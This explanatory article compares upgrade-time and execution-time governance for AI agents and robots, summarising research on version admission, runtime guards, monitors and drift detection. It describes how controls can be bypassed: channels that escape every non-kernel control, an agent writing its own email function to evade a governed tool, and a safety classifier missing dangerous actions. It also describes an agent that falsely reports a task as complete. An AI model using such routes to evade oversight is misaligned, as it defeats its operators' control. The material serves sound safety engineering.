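# Upgrade controls for AI agents and how they differ from execution-time governance

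## What is being controlled when an AI agent is upgraded?

An AI agent is a software system in which a model chooses actions toward a goal and ordinary programs carry those actions out. Agents book meetings, answer customers, edit code and move robot arms. When an agent stays in service for months, its operators replace the model, rewrite the instructions, add tools and install new versions of its skills. Any of these changes can break a safeguard that worked for the previous version.

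Execution-time governance controls whether a single action may run now, and within what limits. For example, a rule might stop an agent from paying out more than $500 without approval. Upgrade-time governance controls whether a new version may join the running system and stay there. For example, a rule might keep a new payment module out of service until it has passed its tests. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) drew the distinction this way for robots in *Governed Capability Evolution*.

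### The parts of an agent, and what can change

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats an agent as a language model joined to program code that manages its actions, tracks the task's progress and communicates with tools and outside services. The agent's behaviour depends on how these parts work together, so a change to any one of them can alter what the agent does, even if the model stays the same.

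*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's system into three layers. The persistent agent holds the memory, a picture of the surroundings and a planner that breaks a goal into steps. Capability modules are packaged skills or tools that the agent can call, each with a manifest, a machine-readable list of its version, interface, dependencies and permissions. The runtime carries out the calls and enforces a set of policies, which here are written rules such as force limits and access rights. In much of robotics, "policy" instead means a learned way of choosing actions.

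In each cycle of such a system, the agent receives an observation, the planner turns it into a task, and the agent picks a skill from the installed modules. The runtime then checks the proposed action against the policy set and either executes or blocks it. The result becomes the next observation. The permissions in a manifest are only requests, which the runtime can grant or refuse.

*Governed Capability Evolution* represents the system's state at time t as R = (A, C, Π, Γ), where A is the persistent agent, C the set of active module versions, Π the policy set and Γ the context in which the rules apply. The context includes the deployment profile, which is the set of rules for one setting, such as simulation, a real robot or a workspace shared with people. In this design, A never changes. An upgrade replaces one module in C with a newer version, so if behaviour shifts afterwards, the operator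 knows which component to suspect.

Software agents rarely have such a fixed point. The nearest thing to a capability module is the agent skill, which Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, describe as a folder built around an instruction file, with a description that tells the agent when to use it, steps to follow, background knowledge and sometimes scripts. They traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 commits (saved changes) on GitHub. Most skills changed little after they were created, and frequent revision was concentrated in a small group of complex, project-specific skills. The sample included only skills with more than three commits, so the typical skill probably changes even less. Upgrade controls are therefore needed most for skills that have to keep up with other software.

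Editing an agent's instruction file works like an upgrade. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measured the effect of revisions that add a rule a program can check, such as an instruction to run a particular command. Across 16 open-weight models, compliance in a single answer rose by an average of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four working agents, which loaded the skill's text only when they judged they needed it, kept about half of that gain in their actions.

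An agent's tools also change, often at times the operator doesn't control. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tested agents while the servers that supply their tools were repeatedly revised, and most kinds of revision made the agents perform worse. Edited tool descriptions and newly added tools hurt performance most, yet an operator might approve a new tool with little review. As for the model itself, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a team that treats switching models like any other change to the agent and runs its full set of evaluations before each switch.

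These changes differ in how much an operator can learn by inspecting them. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that editing a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while retraining alters them. A retrained skill comes with no changelog, and only statistical testing can show how it behaves. An operator can compare an edited prompt with the old one line by line to see what changed in the text, but must still run the agent to find out how its behavior changed.

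### Producing a version and admitting it

*Governed Capability Evolution* separates production from version admission, which a careless upgrade treats as one event. Production creates a candidate version, which does not yet control anything. The candidate may come from retraining, imitation of demonstrations, code written by a language model or a manual edit. Version admission decides whether the candidate may become the active version, the one that the agent's calls reach.

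Whoever produced a candidate upgrade has usually measured its success on a set of tasks. A higher score is not sufficient reason to install the candidate, because it may not reflect what permissions the candidate requests or what happens when it fails. Nor does a developer's intention to make a skill safer show that the skill is safer. Huang and colleagues ran security scanners on skills before and after changes that developers had made for security reasons, and only a small fraction of the changes came with an observable drop in reported risk. Some of the other changes may have reduced risks that the scanners missed.

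Version admission also differs from the decision that the runtime makes at every call, because it compares a new version with the one in service. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes the execution-time decision. The agent proposes an action, the module defines what can run, and a governance layer of six modules determines what may run now. In that paper, invocation admission takes in a proposed call to an installed capability, the rules and the context, and returns yes or no on whether the call may proceed. The version admission function in *Governed Capability Evolution* takes in the candidate, the rules, the context and the version now in service. It can reject the candidate, confine it to isolated tests, let it run without acting, activate it, or activate it tentatively with a rollback or review ready.

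Writers on software agents make much the same separation. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for company agents, the component that proposes a change never executes in production. It submits a candidate with the failures that prompted it, test cases and a way to undo the change, and the candidate then goes through the normal release process. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sorts updates that an agent has made for itself into four states: candidate, audit-passed, canary (acting under tight limits, for instance on a small share of the traffic) and committed. The separation matters most for self-made updates, because without it one system would both write the change and approve it.

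### Four ways an unchecked replacement can fail

*Governed Capability Evolution* names four classes of failure that may follow when a candidate version goes straight into service. The classes are based on the architecture's structure rather than on real incidents. A single bad version can belong to several of them.

Interface breakage occurs when the rest of the system calls the new version using outdated assumptions. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes an agent that schedules an event and enters the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests", but the agent repeats what worked before and fills in "attendees" again. The calendar returns no error and saves the event with nobody invited, and the agent tells the user that everything is arranged. Agents with no earlier experience of the tool mostly got such tasks right.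 Upgrade-time governance covers only changes that go through the agent's operator. Here the calendar service made the change, so the operator had no candidate version to examine.

Policy breakage occurs when the new version of an agent does things that the existing rules do not adequately cover. Suppose a household assistant is allowed to make payments up to a fixed sum, and an update lets it set up standing orders. Each instalment stays under the limit, but there is no rule about standing orders because the old version could not create them.

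A regression is something that the old version did properly and the new version does worse or unsafely. Behavioural regressions are hard to notice when the main metric improves. For example, a customer-service agent might resolve more refund requests after an update because it now retries a failed refund until one goes through, but it might also refund some customers twice.

Recovery degradation goes unnoticed until something else goes wrong. For example, a new version of a file-tidying module might permanently delete unwanted documents to save space, where the old version moved them to the trash. Both versions clear away the documents, but with the new one the user can no longer restore a document removed by mistake. In robots, the equivalent is a system that can no longer return to the earlier version, fall back on another method or stop safely partway through a movement. Huang and colleagues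 found that files for software skills give limited attention to checking results and handling failures, so a reviewer may have no written recovery path to compare between versions.

### The seven stages

Against these failures, Qin and colleagues set a pipeline of seven stages, run by a software component that they call the upgrade manager.

1. Registration: the upgrade manager records the candidate in a version registry, along with its origin, permissions and dependencies, and keeps it out of reach of the agent's calls.
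2. Compatibility checks: the upgrade manager examines the candidate's interface, policy coverage, behaviour and prospects of recovery, then rejects it or sends it on.
3. Sandbox evaluation: the candidate runs in isolation on chosen tasks and under injected faults, such as noise, delay or a missing tool.
4. Shadow deployment: the candidate receives the same live inputs as the active version, but only the active version acts.
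5. Gated activation: the upgrade manager makes the candidate active if the evidence meets the thresholds for the deployment profile, sometimes on conditions such as human approval.
6. Online monitoring: the upgrade manager tracks the activated version for signs that it should restrict or withdraw it.
7. Rollback with audit: the upgrade manager makes the previous version active again if the new one deteriorates, and keeps a record of the whole history.

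Almost all upgrade controls for AI agents come from the way companies release web services and machine-learning models. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the standard methods. A shadow deployment logs a candidate's outputs on live traffic without serving them to anyone, and a canary release sends a small fraction of the traffic to the new version and compares quality, speed and cost. Teams release in steps because tests before release cannot fully predict behaviour afterwards. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues say that versioning, staged promotion and rollback are ordinary practice, and that the difference is in what is being released. An ordinary web service runs fixed logic behind a declared interface, so a test on a fixed input can settle whether it is correct, whereas a retrained skill has to be judged on a sample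 of trial runs, which makes the result subject to sampling error.

The adaptation to robot agents dates from April 2026, and *Governed Capability Evolution* includes a table comparing robots with web services. A web company can split traffic among many copies of a service, but a robot has one arm, which two versions cannot control at once, so the shadow copy runs in a parallel simulator. This is also why the seven stages contain no canary release in the strict sense. A web service's health is measured by error rates and response times, whereas a robot module has to be judged from traces of what it did, including rule violations and anomalies. An operator rolls back a web service by routing traffic to the old copy, but a robot's runtime must restore the earlier module and then verify again that the rules fit it.

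Software agents fall somewhere between the two columns of that table. Many serve enough users for a canary release. The customer-support team, for example, gives a new version 1–5% of traffic at first. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic's developers updated the Claude Research system by running old and new versions side by side and shifting traffic gradually, because an update could otherwise reach agents in the middle of a long task. But a software agent that alters records or triggers outside processes can do lasting damage even with a small share of traffic. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore suggests a traffic split for an agent that only reads and summarises, and shadow running or human approval for one that can change things.

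### The test bed

To test the pipeline, Qin and colleagues built a robot arm in PyBullet, a physics simulator, and gave it three capability modules, for grasping an object, aligning it with a target and placing it. They randomized the objects' positions and added sensor noise and delays.

Qin and colleagues prepared 14 candidates for each of three modules, 6 benign and 8 deliberately faulty (42 in all, 18 benign and 24 faulty). They describe the eight faulty candidates as two for each class of failure, but in the scores they report, the two recovery failures are replaced by two "marginal" candidates, each with slight defects in policy coverage, behaviour and recovery. The test bed therefore has no clear-cut case of lost recovery, which weakens any conclusion about that class. The 24 faulty candidates are also only eight designs, each used in all three modules. Qin and colleagues acknowledge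 a further weakness, which is that the same people designed both the checks and the faults.

The main experiment compared three strategies. Under the static strategy, the arm keeps its original modules. Under naïve upgrade, each new candidate immediately replaces the active version, and under governed upgrade, it must first go through the seven stages. In each round, one module receives a new candidate, the strategy determines whether it is activated, and the arm then attempts a new set of randomised tasks. A separate experiment tested the governed pipeline under three deployment profiles: a relaxed one for simulation, a strict one with tighter limits meant for a real robot, and one for a workspace shared with people, where risky activations need approval. All three profiles were run in the simulator. The written plan specifies 5 random seeds (repeats under different random conditions) and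 8 rounds of upgrades, but the reported results for the main comparison are based on 15 seeds and 6 rounds.

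## What do execution-time governance modules do?

Even after a capability module has passed version admission, every call to it goes through the execution-time layer. Qin and colleagues place this layer inside the online-monitoring stage of their upgrade pipeline. Their paper *Harnessing Embodied Agents* lists the layer's six modules: capability admission, a policy guard, an execution watcher, a recovery manager, a human override and an audit log. The paper's worked example is a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to fetch an object from a workspace it shares with people.

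### Before the robot moves

The agent splits the instruction into four calls: drive to the object, locate it, grasp it and carry it back. Each call reaches the governance layer as a structured request that names the capability module and gives its parameters, such as which object to pick up and where to grip it. The layer checks the request against the module's manifest. A manifest for grasping might state that the object must be visible, the arm must be ready and the module needs permission to manipulate objects. It might also list the risk as medium and include a way to back out, which is to let go and retract the arm.

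Capability admission comes first. It checks that the module exists, is registered for the current deployment profile and has the permissions it needs. The formal definition allows only yes or no, but the working pipeline can accept a call, reject it, defer it if it may be acceptable later, or escalate it to a person. In the example, driving and locating are accepted immediately.

The policy guard then checks how the robot would carry out the call. Each of its rules pairs a condition with an outcome (allow, modify, deny or escalate). Here it modifies the grasp, lowering the force and speed because people share the workspace. The agent doesn't have to plan again. Under a simulation profile, the same request might go through unchanged.

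Most of the guard's limits, such as maximum forces and forbidden zones, apply to one request at a time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations come from a sequence of steps. An office agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send email, but emailing an outsider right after reading the database could leak data. They propose rules that take all of the agent's steps so far as an input. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but any guard that keeps no history has the gap it describes.

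### When a person walks in

While the arm is moving, the execution watcher reads the controller's state, the sensors, the timing and the number of retries. In the example, it detects a person entering the robot's proximity zone. The grasp broke no rule when it began, so no check before launch could have caught this. The layer pauses the arm and hands the decision to a human supervisor, and the robot resumes once the person has left.

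If the grip then proves unstable, the recovery manager runs a routine that moves the object to a safe position. Its other options are to retry a limited number of times, return to an earlier safe state, switch to a less risky mode, stop so that the agent can plan again, or ask a person to take over. The choice depends partly on the deployment profile. A simulated robot may retry a failed grasp, whereas a real one holding something fragile may have to stop and wait for confirmation. Qin and colleagues use "rollback" in this paper to mean a return to a safe physical state, which differs from version rollback because the module's version stays the same.

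The human override can require approval before an action or only after an escalation, and it can let people interrupt the robot, take control of it or review its actions afterwards. The audit log records the proposal, each decision, the sensor data and every intervention, so the log of the fetch would include the gentler grip, the pause and any repositioning. If the governance layer crashes, all actions halt by default. Qin and colleagues concede that halting can itself cause failures when time is short.

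### The guarantee that every request is checked

The first of the paper's two propositions about the layer is that a request reaches the machine only if capability admission has accepted it and the policy guard has returned "allow" or "modify".

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a request reached the machine without meeting both conditions. The machine accepts commands only from the governance layer's output, so the request must have gone through the layer. If admission had refused it, it would never have reached the guard. If the guard had denied or escalated it, the layer would have forwarded nothing. Either way, it could not have reached the machine.

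This argument depends almost entirely on the premise that requests have no other channel. Qin and colleagues examined 240,000 logged decisions from their simulation and found no request that had bypassed the two checks. That confirms that the code follows the design, but it can't show that a real installation has no other channel.

The proposition also does not guarantee that the checks give the right answer. In the simulated trials, 17 of 507 unauthorised requests passed both checks. These cases depended on context, such as when the agent called a registered module in a setting where it had no clearance. Neither check compares the module with the version it replaced.

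Software agents often have many other channels. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and shows which of them a control can check from each place where controls are usually put. Five paths escape every control outside the operating system's kernel, the core program that manages files, processes and network connections. These five include a background process that keeps running after the call that started it has ended, and a job that the agent hands to a scheduler.

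Toyoda and colleagues also tested part of this map with 15 actions that covered four of the paths, comparing each control's records with kernel-level observations. One set-up combined a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit with the agent program's own permission checks. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked in every run. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven actions but missed all the tool calls because its monitoring points did not cover them.

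An agent that can write code may even open a new channel itself. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the email tool that the rules cover. The premise is easier to believe for a robot arm with a single command interface, if no other program can send commands to it. But the layer also needs separate calls to check. Some robots instead use a learned model that turns camera images directly into movements, so their controls would have to limit speeds or positions.

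### How many violations the watcher should catch

Proposition 2 concerns the watcher. Each deployment profile i has a sensitivity s_i, which is the probability that one check detects a given violation, and a weight w_i, which is the share of trials run under that profile. The expected detection rate is then the weighted average of the sensitivities, Σ w_i s_i. The experiment used four equally likely profiles, with sensitivities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9:

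0.25 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.60

The observed rate was 0.613. Qin and colleagues attribute the small surplus to repeated checks. If the watcher misses a violation that lasts, it can still detect it on a later check. When each check has sensitivity s, the probability of detecting the violation at least once in k independent checks is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a sensitivity of 0.3, one check finds 30% of violations, two find 51% and five find 83%.

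The formula is right, but the surplus of 1.3 percentage points is weak evidence that repeated checks made a difference, because the standard deviation between random seeds was 2.0. If every violation had received two independent checks, the expected average would have been 0.79. Checks are also less likely to be independent outside a simulation. For example, a camera whose view is blocked will probably miss the same person at the next check.

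The larger problem is that the authors set the sensitivities as parameters rather than measuring them on a sensor or a detection program. For each violation, the simulation in effect decides at random whether it is detected, with odds set by the chosen sensitivity, so a detection rate near 60% mostly reflects the experiment's own settings.

To address the worry about circularity, Qin and colleagues gave all four profiles the same sensitivity and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%, which they take as proof of a real trade-off. But raising the probability of detection in a simulation is bound to raise the detection rate. The supposed trade-off is that a more sensitive watcher also raises more false alarms, but the results they report for the sweep cover detection, unsafe continuation and recovery, not false alarms.

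The sweep also fits the formula less well than the main result does. At a uniform sensitivity of 0.6, the watcher detected 46.9% of violations, not the 60% given by the formula. This is probably because it responds to people nearby only when the sensitivity is above 0.7. With one of the six types of violation not detected, the formula would give 0.6 × 5/6, or 50%, which is much closer to the measured rate.

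### The simulated trials

The simulated robot was a UR5e, a common industrial arm, on a mobile base. Each trial used one of six capability modules and one of the four profiles, both chosen at random. Half of the trials contained an unauthorised request. In the other half, the request was legitimate but something went wrong after launch: too much force, too much speed, too many retries, a failed result, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming close. Each method had 1,000 trials, spread over five random seeds.

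Qin and colleagues compared the full layer with five alternatives. One had no governance, one applied fixed rules before launch, and one put separate safety checks inside each module. The other two were their own reconstructions of published robot filters: AutoRT, which screens proposed tasks against a written "constitution", and RoboGuard, which checks plans in two stages.

The full layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, as did both reconstructed filters, which ran the same admission and policy rules. The fixed rules and the in-module checks each stopped 59.5%. After launch, the full layer detected 61.3% of violations and the in-module checks 35.1%. The other methods detected none because they were built without a watcher.

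The full governance layer cut unsafe continuation, in which the robot carries on despite a violation, from 100% without governance to 22.2%. It also raised the success rate of recovery from failures from 33.4% to 90.7%. Returning the robot to an earlier physical state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some modules have nothing that can be reversed.

The reported 22.2% rate of unsafe continuation may be too low, since the watcher missed 38.7% of violations. The sweep has a similar gap. At zero sensitivity the watcher detects nothing, yet unsafe continuation is 79.6%, not 100%. The gap stays at about 20 points up to a sensitivity of 0.6 and shrinks to about 4 points at 0.8, by which time the watcher has begun to respond to people nearby. This pattern suggests that the simulation doesn't count a person's approach as unsafe continuation when the watcher's profile is set to ignore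 it.

The simulated watcher detected only 24.8% of approaches by people, the worst result for any type of violation. Proximity sensing was on in just one of the four profiles, the one for workspaces shared with people, and 24.8% is close to that profile's share of the trials. Within that profile, which the fetch example uses, the watcher would detect roughly nine in ten approaches. The risk is that someone walks in unexpectedly while a robot is running under the ordinary real-robot profile, where proximity sensing is off.

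*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot in a real factory cell with a monitor that stops it when anything enters its work area and slows it to 70% of normal speed when something enters a band around that area. Both happened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload materials. The developers call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

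In the simulated trials, the layer blocked none of the 493 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear separation of permitted and forbidden actions, and they expect some wrongful refusals in practice. Delay is less of a concern because the checks before launch took under a microsecond. Messages between programs on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, but a control loop for an arm typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. Reflexes that must work faster than that belong in the controller itself.

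### Removing one module at a time

Qin and colleagues removed every module except the audit log, one at a time, to find out what each contributes. These were separate runs, so the figures for the complete layer differ slightly from the main results.

| Module removed | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Runtime violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery | What the removal destroys |
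|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 58.5% | 24.1% | 93.0% | Nothing |
| Capability admission | 50.9% | 58.4% | 24.2% | 91.2% | Nearly half of the interception |
| Policy guard | 56.7% | 61.1% | 21.5% | 92.2% | About two-fifths of the interception |
| Execution watcher | 97.2% | 0% | 100% | 89.9% | All detection after launch |
| Recovery manager | 97.2% | 57.8% | 24.8% | 31.1% | Two-thirds of recoveries, and all compliance with the recovery rules |
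| Human override | 79.3% | 60.5% | 22.1% | 91.6% | The block on risky actions that nobody approved |

The complete layer intercepts nearly everything, but removing either admission or the policy guard lowers the interception rate to little more than half, so the two modules must catch largely different requests. Removing the watcher does not change interception, so its contribution lies elsewhere. Small differences elsewhere in the table, such as the slightly higher detection rate without the policy guard, are within the variation between seeds.

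In a further test, the layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval when the human override was in place, and allowed every such request without it. The simulation generated the approvals at random, so the test measured whether the layer enforces approval decisions, but not how well a person would make them.

People can be poor at deciding which actions to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, and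 Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement. Still, a gate that blocks every unapproved action gives little protection if people approve almost everything.

### Comparable systems for software agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, called auto mode. Read-only tools and edits inside the user's project run without a further check. Every other action goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a human.

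This corresponds fairly closely to admission, the policy guard and escalation. A separate watcher is less necessary because a coding agent mostly runs short commands, and the classifier can check each one before it executes.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors, whereas Qin and colleagues chose their watcher's sensitivity. The classifier missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions (17%), though the sample is too small for a precise rate. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands.

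*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is closer to the policy guard alone. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, before a household robot pours a liquid, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't. In tests across ten kinds of hazard, the rules prevented every hazardous outcome, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

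Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so here too the results partly reflect that preparation. In a fairer trial, a language model wrote rules for a coding agent from a sample of the cases. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model had not seen.

Execution-time governance can block calls with only a small drop in completed tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that agents on the τ²-bench benchmark completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 70.9% with one that explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. The guard refused 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. The effect on task completion varied between models, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

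## Why can execution-time modules miss an unsafe upgrade?

A new version of a module can obey every execution-time rule and still be worse than the version it replaced. Qin and colleagues base their case for a separate upgrade layer on this possibility. Their argument has four steps:

1. Execution-time modules judge each call against fixed limits, such as a maximum force, and don't ask how an earlier version behaved.
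2. A new version can change a module's usual behaviour while every call stays within those limits.
3. Whether the change is a fault depends partly on what the old version did, because other parts of the system may rely on it.
4. Some control therefore has to compare the new version with the old one.

### The gripper example

In the paper's example, version 1.3 of a module for grasping objects replaces version 1.2 and succeeds more often. It also grips with 40% more force and no longer checks alignment before grasping. The force is still below the hard limit and the alignment check was optional, so the policy guard allows every grasp.

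Qin and colleagues give no figures for the forces, but suppose the limit is 20 newtons and version 1.2 gripped with 12. Version 1.3 then grips with 16.8, which shrinks the margin from 8 newtons to 3.2. A small disturbance that used to be harmless can now bring the grip close to the limit. In the paper's example, these near-violations raise the share of grasps with an anomaly from 5% to 18%.

The missing alignment check matters once a grasp has failed, because the rollback procedure relied on it. With version 1.3, rollback starts from an unverified position. A canary release might not reveal either problem. If it measured only speed and error rate, version 1.3 would look like an improvement.

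Qin and colleagues conclude that execution-time governance would find nothing wrong. That is true of the policy guard but probably too strong for the execution watcher, which they describe in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* as checking for instability, timeouts and drift during a call. The watcher might flag many of the anomalous grasps, but it doesn't have version 1.2's anomaly rate for comparison. Version 1.2 had an anomaly in one of every 20 grasps, so a single anomaly is no evidence against version 1.3.

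Over 50 grasps, version 1.2 would average 2.5 anomalies and version 1.3 would average 9. If grasps are independent, an alarm set at seven anomalies would go off about 1% of the time with version 1.2 and about 82% of the time with version 1.3. A runtime could easily count the anomalies, but someone has to know version 1.2's 5% anomaly rate to choose that threshold.

The damaged recovery procedure is harder for the runtime to detect, because counting anomalies does not reveal it. Unless someone tests the procedure in advance, the first sign of trouble is a failed grasp that the robot can't recover from.

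The experiment covers only half of this example. Qin and colleagues report that 6 of their 24 faulty candidates had exactly this pattern. But in their table of scores, these candidates lose points only for behaviour, and their recovery compatibility stays at the maximum of 1.00, so the screening caught modules that behaved worse but whose recovery still worked. Qin and colleagues also don't report how many of the six the policy guard or the watcher would have caught, so the claim that execution-time governance misses them is based on reasoning and wasn't tested.

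### What each layer judges

| | Execution-time governance | Upgrade-time governance |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | One call to an installed module | A candidate version of a module, and later the activated version |
| Point of comparison | The rules and deployment profile now in force | The version in service, as well as the rules and profile |
| Evidence | The request, the module's manifest and live signals from this run | Both versions' manifests and records of many runs |
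| Possible outcomes before the start | Accept, reject, defer or escalate the call; then allow, modify, deny or escalate it | Reject, test in isolation, run without control, activate, or activate with rollback or review ready |
| Possible outcomes afterwards | Continue, pause, stop, return to a safe state or hand over to a person | Continue, restrict, escalate or restore the previous version |
| What reversal means | The robot returns to an earlier safe physical state | The previous version becomes active again |

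The words "admission", "monitoring" and "rollback" mean different things in upgrade control and execution-time governance. Version 1.3 of a module could pass invocation admission thousands of times without anyone having decided that it should be installed in the robot. If the runtime blocks one of its calls, the module is still installed and can make another.

Call monitoring checks whether a single call is still safe and making progress, and it ends when the call does. Monitoring a version requires adding up results over many calls, including successes, policy warnings, anomalies and human interventions. A version can have a poor record even if the runtime handled each call correctly.

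Confusing the two kinds of rollback could be dangerous. Suppose a grasp slips, and the runtime returns the robot to a safe state by putting the object down and retracting the arm. The log may record a successful rollback, but version 1.3 is still active and will grip the next object just as hard. Likewise, restoring version 1.2 does not release an object that the gripper is already holding.

### What the upgrade layer reuses and adds

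Qin and colleagues built the upgrade layer on top of the execution-time layer. It reuses the watcher, recovery manager, human override, audit log and deployment profiles unchanged. Capability admission and the policy guard still check ordinary calls.

The main addition is the upgrade manager, which runs the seven stages. The upgrade layer also takes the watcher's data and applies counters and thresholds specific to newly activated versions.

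This reuse saves work, but the upgrade layer inherits the watcher's weaknesses. A watcher that misses some anomalies can still be used to compare two versions if it misses the same share in each. If it detected 61% of anomalies, the rise from 5% to 18% would appear as a rise from about 3% to 11%. But if it can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, the new version can be much worse in that respect without the records showing it. Qin and colleagues warn that a weak monitor can make the whole upgrade process look safer than it is.

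### Could tighter limits do the job?

An operator could respond to the gripper example by lowering the force limit. With the illustrative figures above, a cap just over 12 newtons would make the policy guard reduce version 1.3's grip. But the operator would have taken that cap from version 1.2's behaviour, so the comparison with the old version would still happen, only earlier, when someone set the limit.

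A single cap also has to suit every object. Suppose version 1.2 used 18 newtons for heavy objects and 12 for light ones. A cap high enough for the heavy objects would let version 1.3 use 16.8 newtons on the light ones. The operator could set a separate cap for each kind of object, but those caps would be a detailed description of how version 1.2 behaved.

No force limit would reveal the missing alignment check. The guard would need a rule that blocks every grasp until the check has run. That rule would work and would also protect the rollback procedure from later versions. But someone must first know that the procedure depends on the check, which the designers had made optional. Comparing the two versions is one way to discover the dependency, and a runtime rule can then enforce it.

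Under the method in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, an agent's operating limits can be versioned separately from the description of its required behaviour. This is useful when the limits change more often than the behaviour, and it makes them easier to tighten. Each upgrade still needs a decision, because someone has to check whether the current limits suit the new module.

### Could a runtime that detects drift do it?

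A runtime that keeps its own record of past behaviour is a more serious challenge to the argument. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for software agents. The system records how an agent normally behaves when it pursues a given goal, including which tools it uses and the order of its steps. It then measures how far recent behaviour has moved from that baseline.

For events such as tool calls, MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two frequency distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.

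A detector of this kind could find both changes in the gripper, because force can be measured and the alignment check that used to precede each grasp is now missing. The robot's goal is the same, so a detector that keeps one baseline per goal would still be using the record from version 1.2. Qin and colleagues' claim that only upgrade-time governance would flag version 1.3 is therefore too strong, since a runtime with that record could flag it too.

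However, it could do so only after version 1.3 had started to act. It would also raise alarms for improvements, because a better module departs from the baseline too. Frequent upgrades would therefore cause frequent alarms. An operator could avoid them by resetting the baseline at every upgrade, but that would discard the record needed to compare versions. When MI9 lacks a baseline, it uses one from a similar goal if it can, and otherwise applies cautious thresholds while it collects data.

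MI9 also has no way to restore an earlier version. It can monitor the agent more closely, stop it from making new plans, take away some of its tools, or isolate it so that its tool calls have no real effect. Similar measures could limit the harm from version 1.3, but they would leave the robot with a restricted gripper even though a working version was available. Qin and colleagues see MI9 as a complement to their own system and would place it in the online-monitoring stage.

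Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model, and a language model also judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations. They set out to cover the risks of drifting goals, skipped policy steps, growing permissions and coordination failures between agents. They did not test replacing a component, so the high detection rate is weak evidence about upgrades.

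### Where behavioural contracts fall short

Another approach is to write down what the agent must do and enforce it throughout each session. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts with four parts: conditions for starting, conditions that must hold throughout, rules about actions, and steps for recovery. Since language models vary from run to run, the contract allows some deviation. It must hold with probability at least p, deviations must stay within a tolerance δ, and the agent must recover within k steps.

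Bhardwaj also gives a formula for drift, the agent's gradual departure from its contract during a session. Drift builds up at a rate α, and enforcement removes it at a rate γD, where D is the current drift. The two rates balance when α = γD, so the expected drift settles at D* = α/γ. The result requires γ to be greater than α. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, for example, drift settles at 0.2.

The formula describes one version of an agent, and a new version may have a different α or γ under the same contract. The contract may also be loose enough to accept both versions. If the gripper's contract tolerated anomalies in up to 20% of grasps, version 1.2 would satisfy it with 5% and version 1.3 with 18%, so the operator would not learn that anomalies had more than tripled.

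In Bhardwaj's experiments, which covered 1,980 sessions with seven models, recovery always succeeded with the frontier models, but the success rate was as low as 17% with the worst model. These results suggest that an operator who switched from a frontier model to the worst one could keep the same contract but lose most of the agent's ability to recover.

Qin and colleagues say that contracts apply within a single version, whereas their policy check compares the candidate with the active version. Their formula for the check doesn't quite match that description, because its inputs are the candidate, the rules and the context, but not the active version. Their interface, behaviour and recovery checks do use the active version, so the contrast with contracts holds for the upgrade layer as a whole.

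Bhardwaj built a separate tool to test whether an agent still meets its contracts after a change. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a regression as p_new < p_base − δ, where p_new and p_base are the success probabilities of the new and old versions, and δ is the largest drop the operator will accept. Unlike a contract, this definition can't be applied without a value for p_base.

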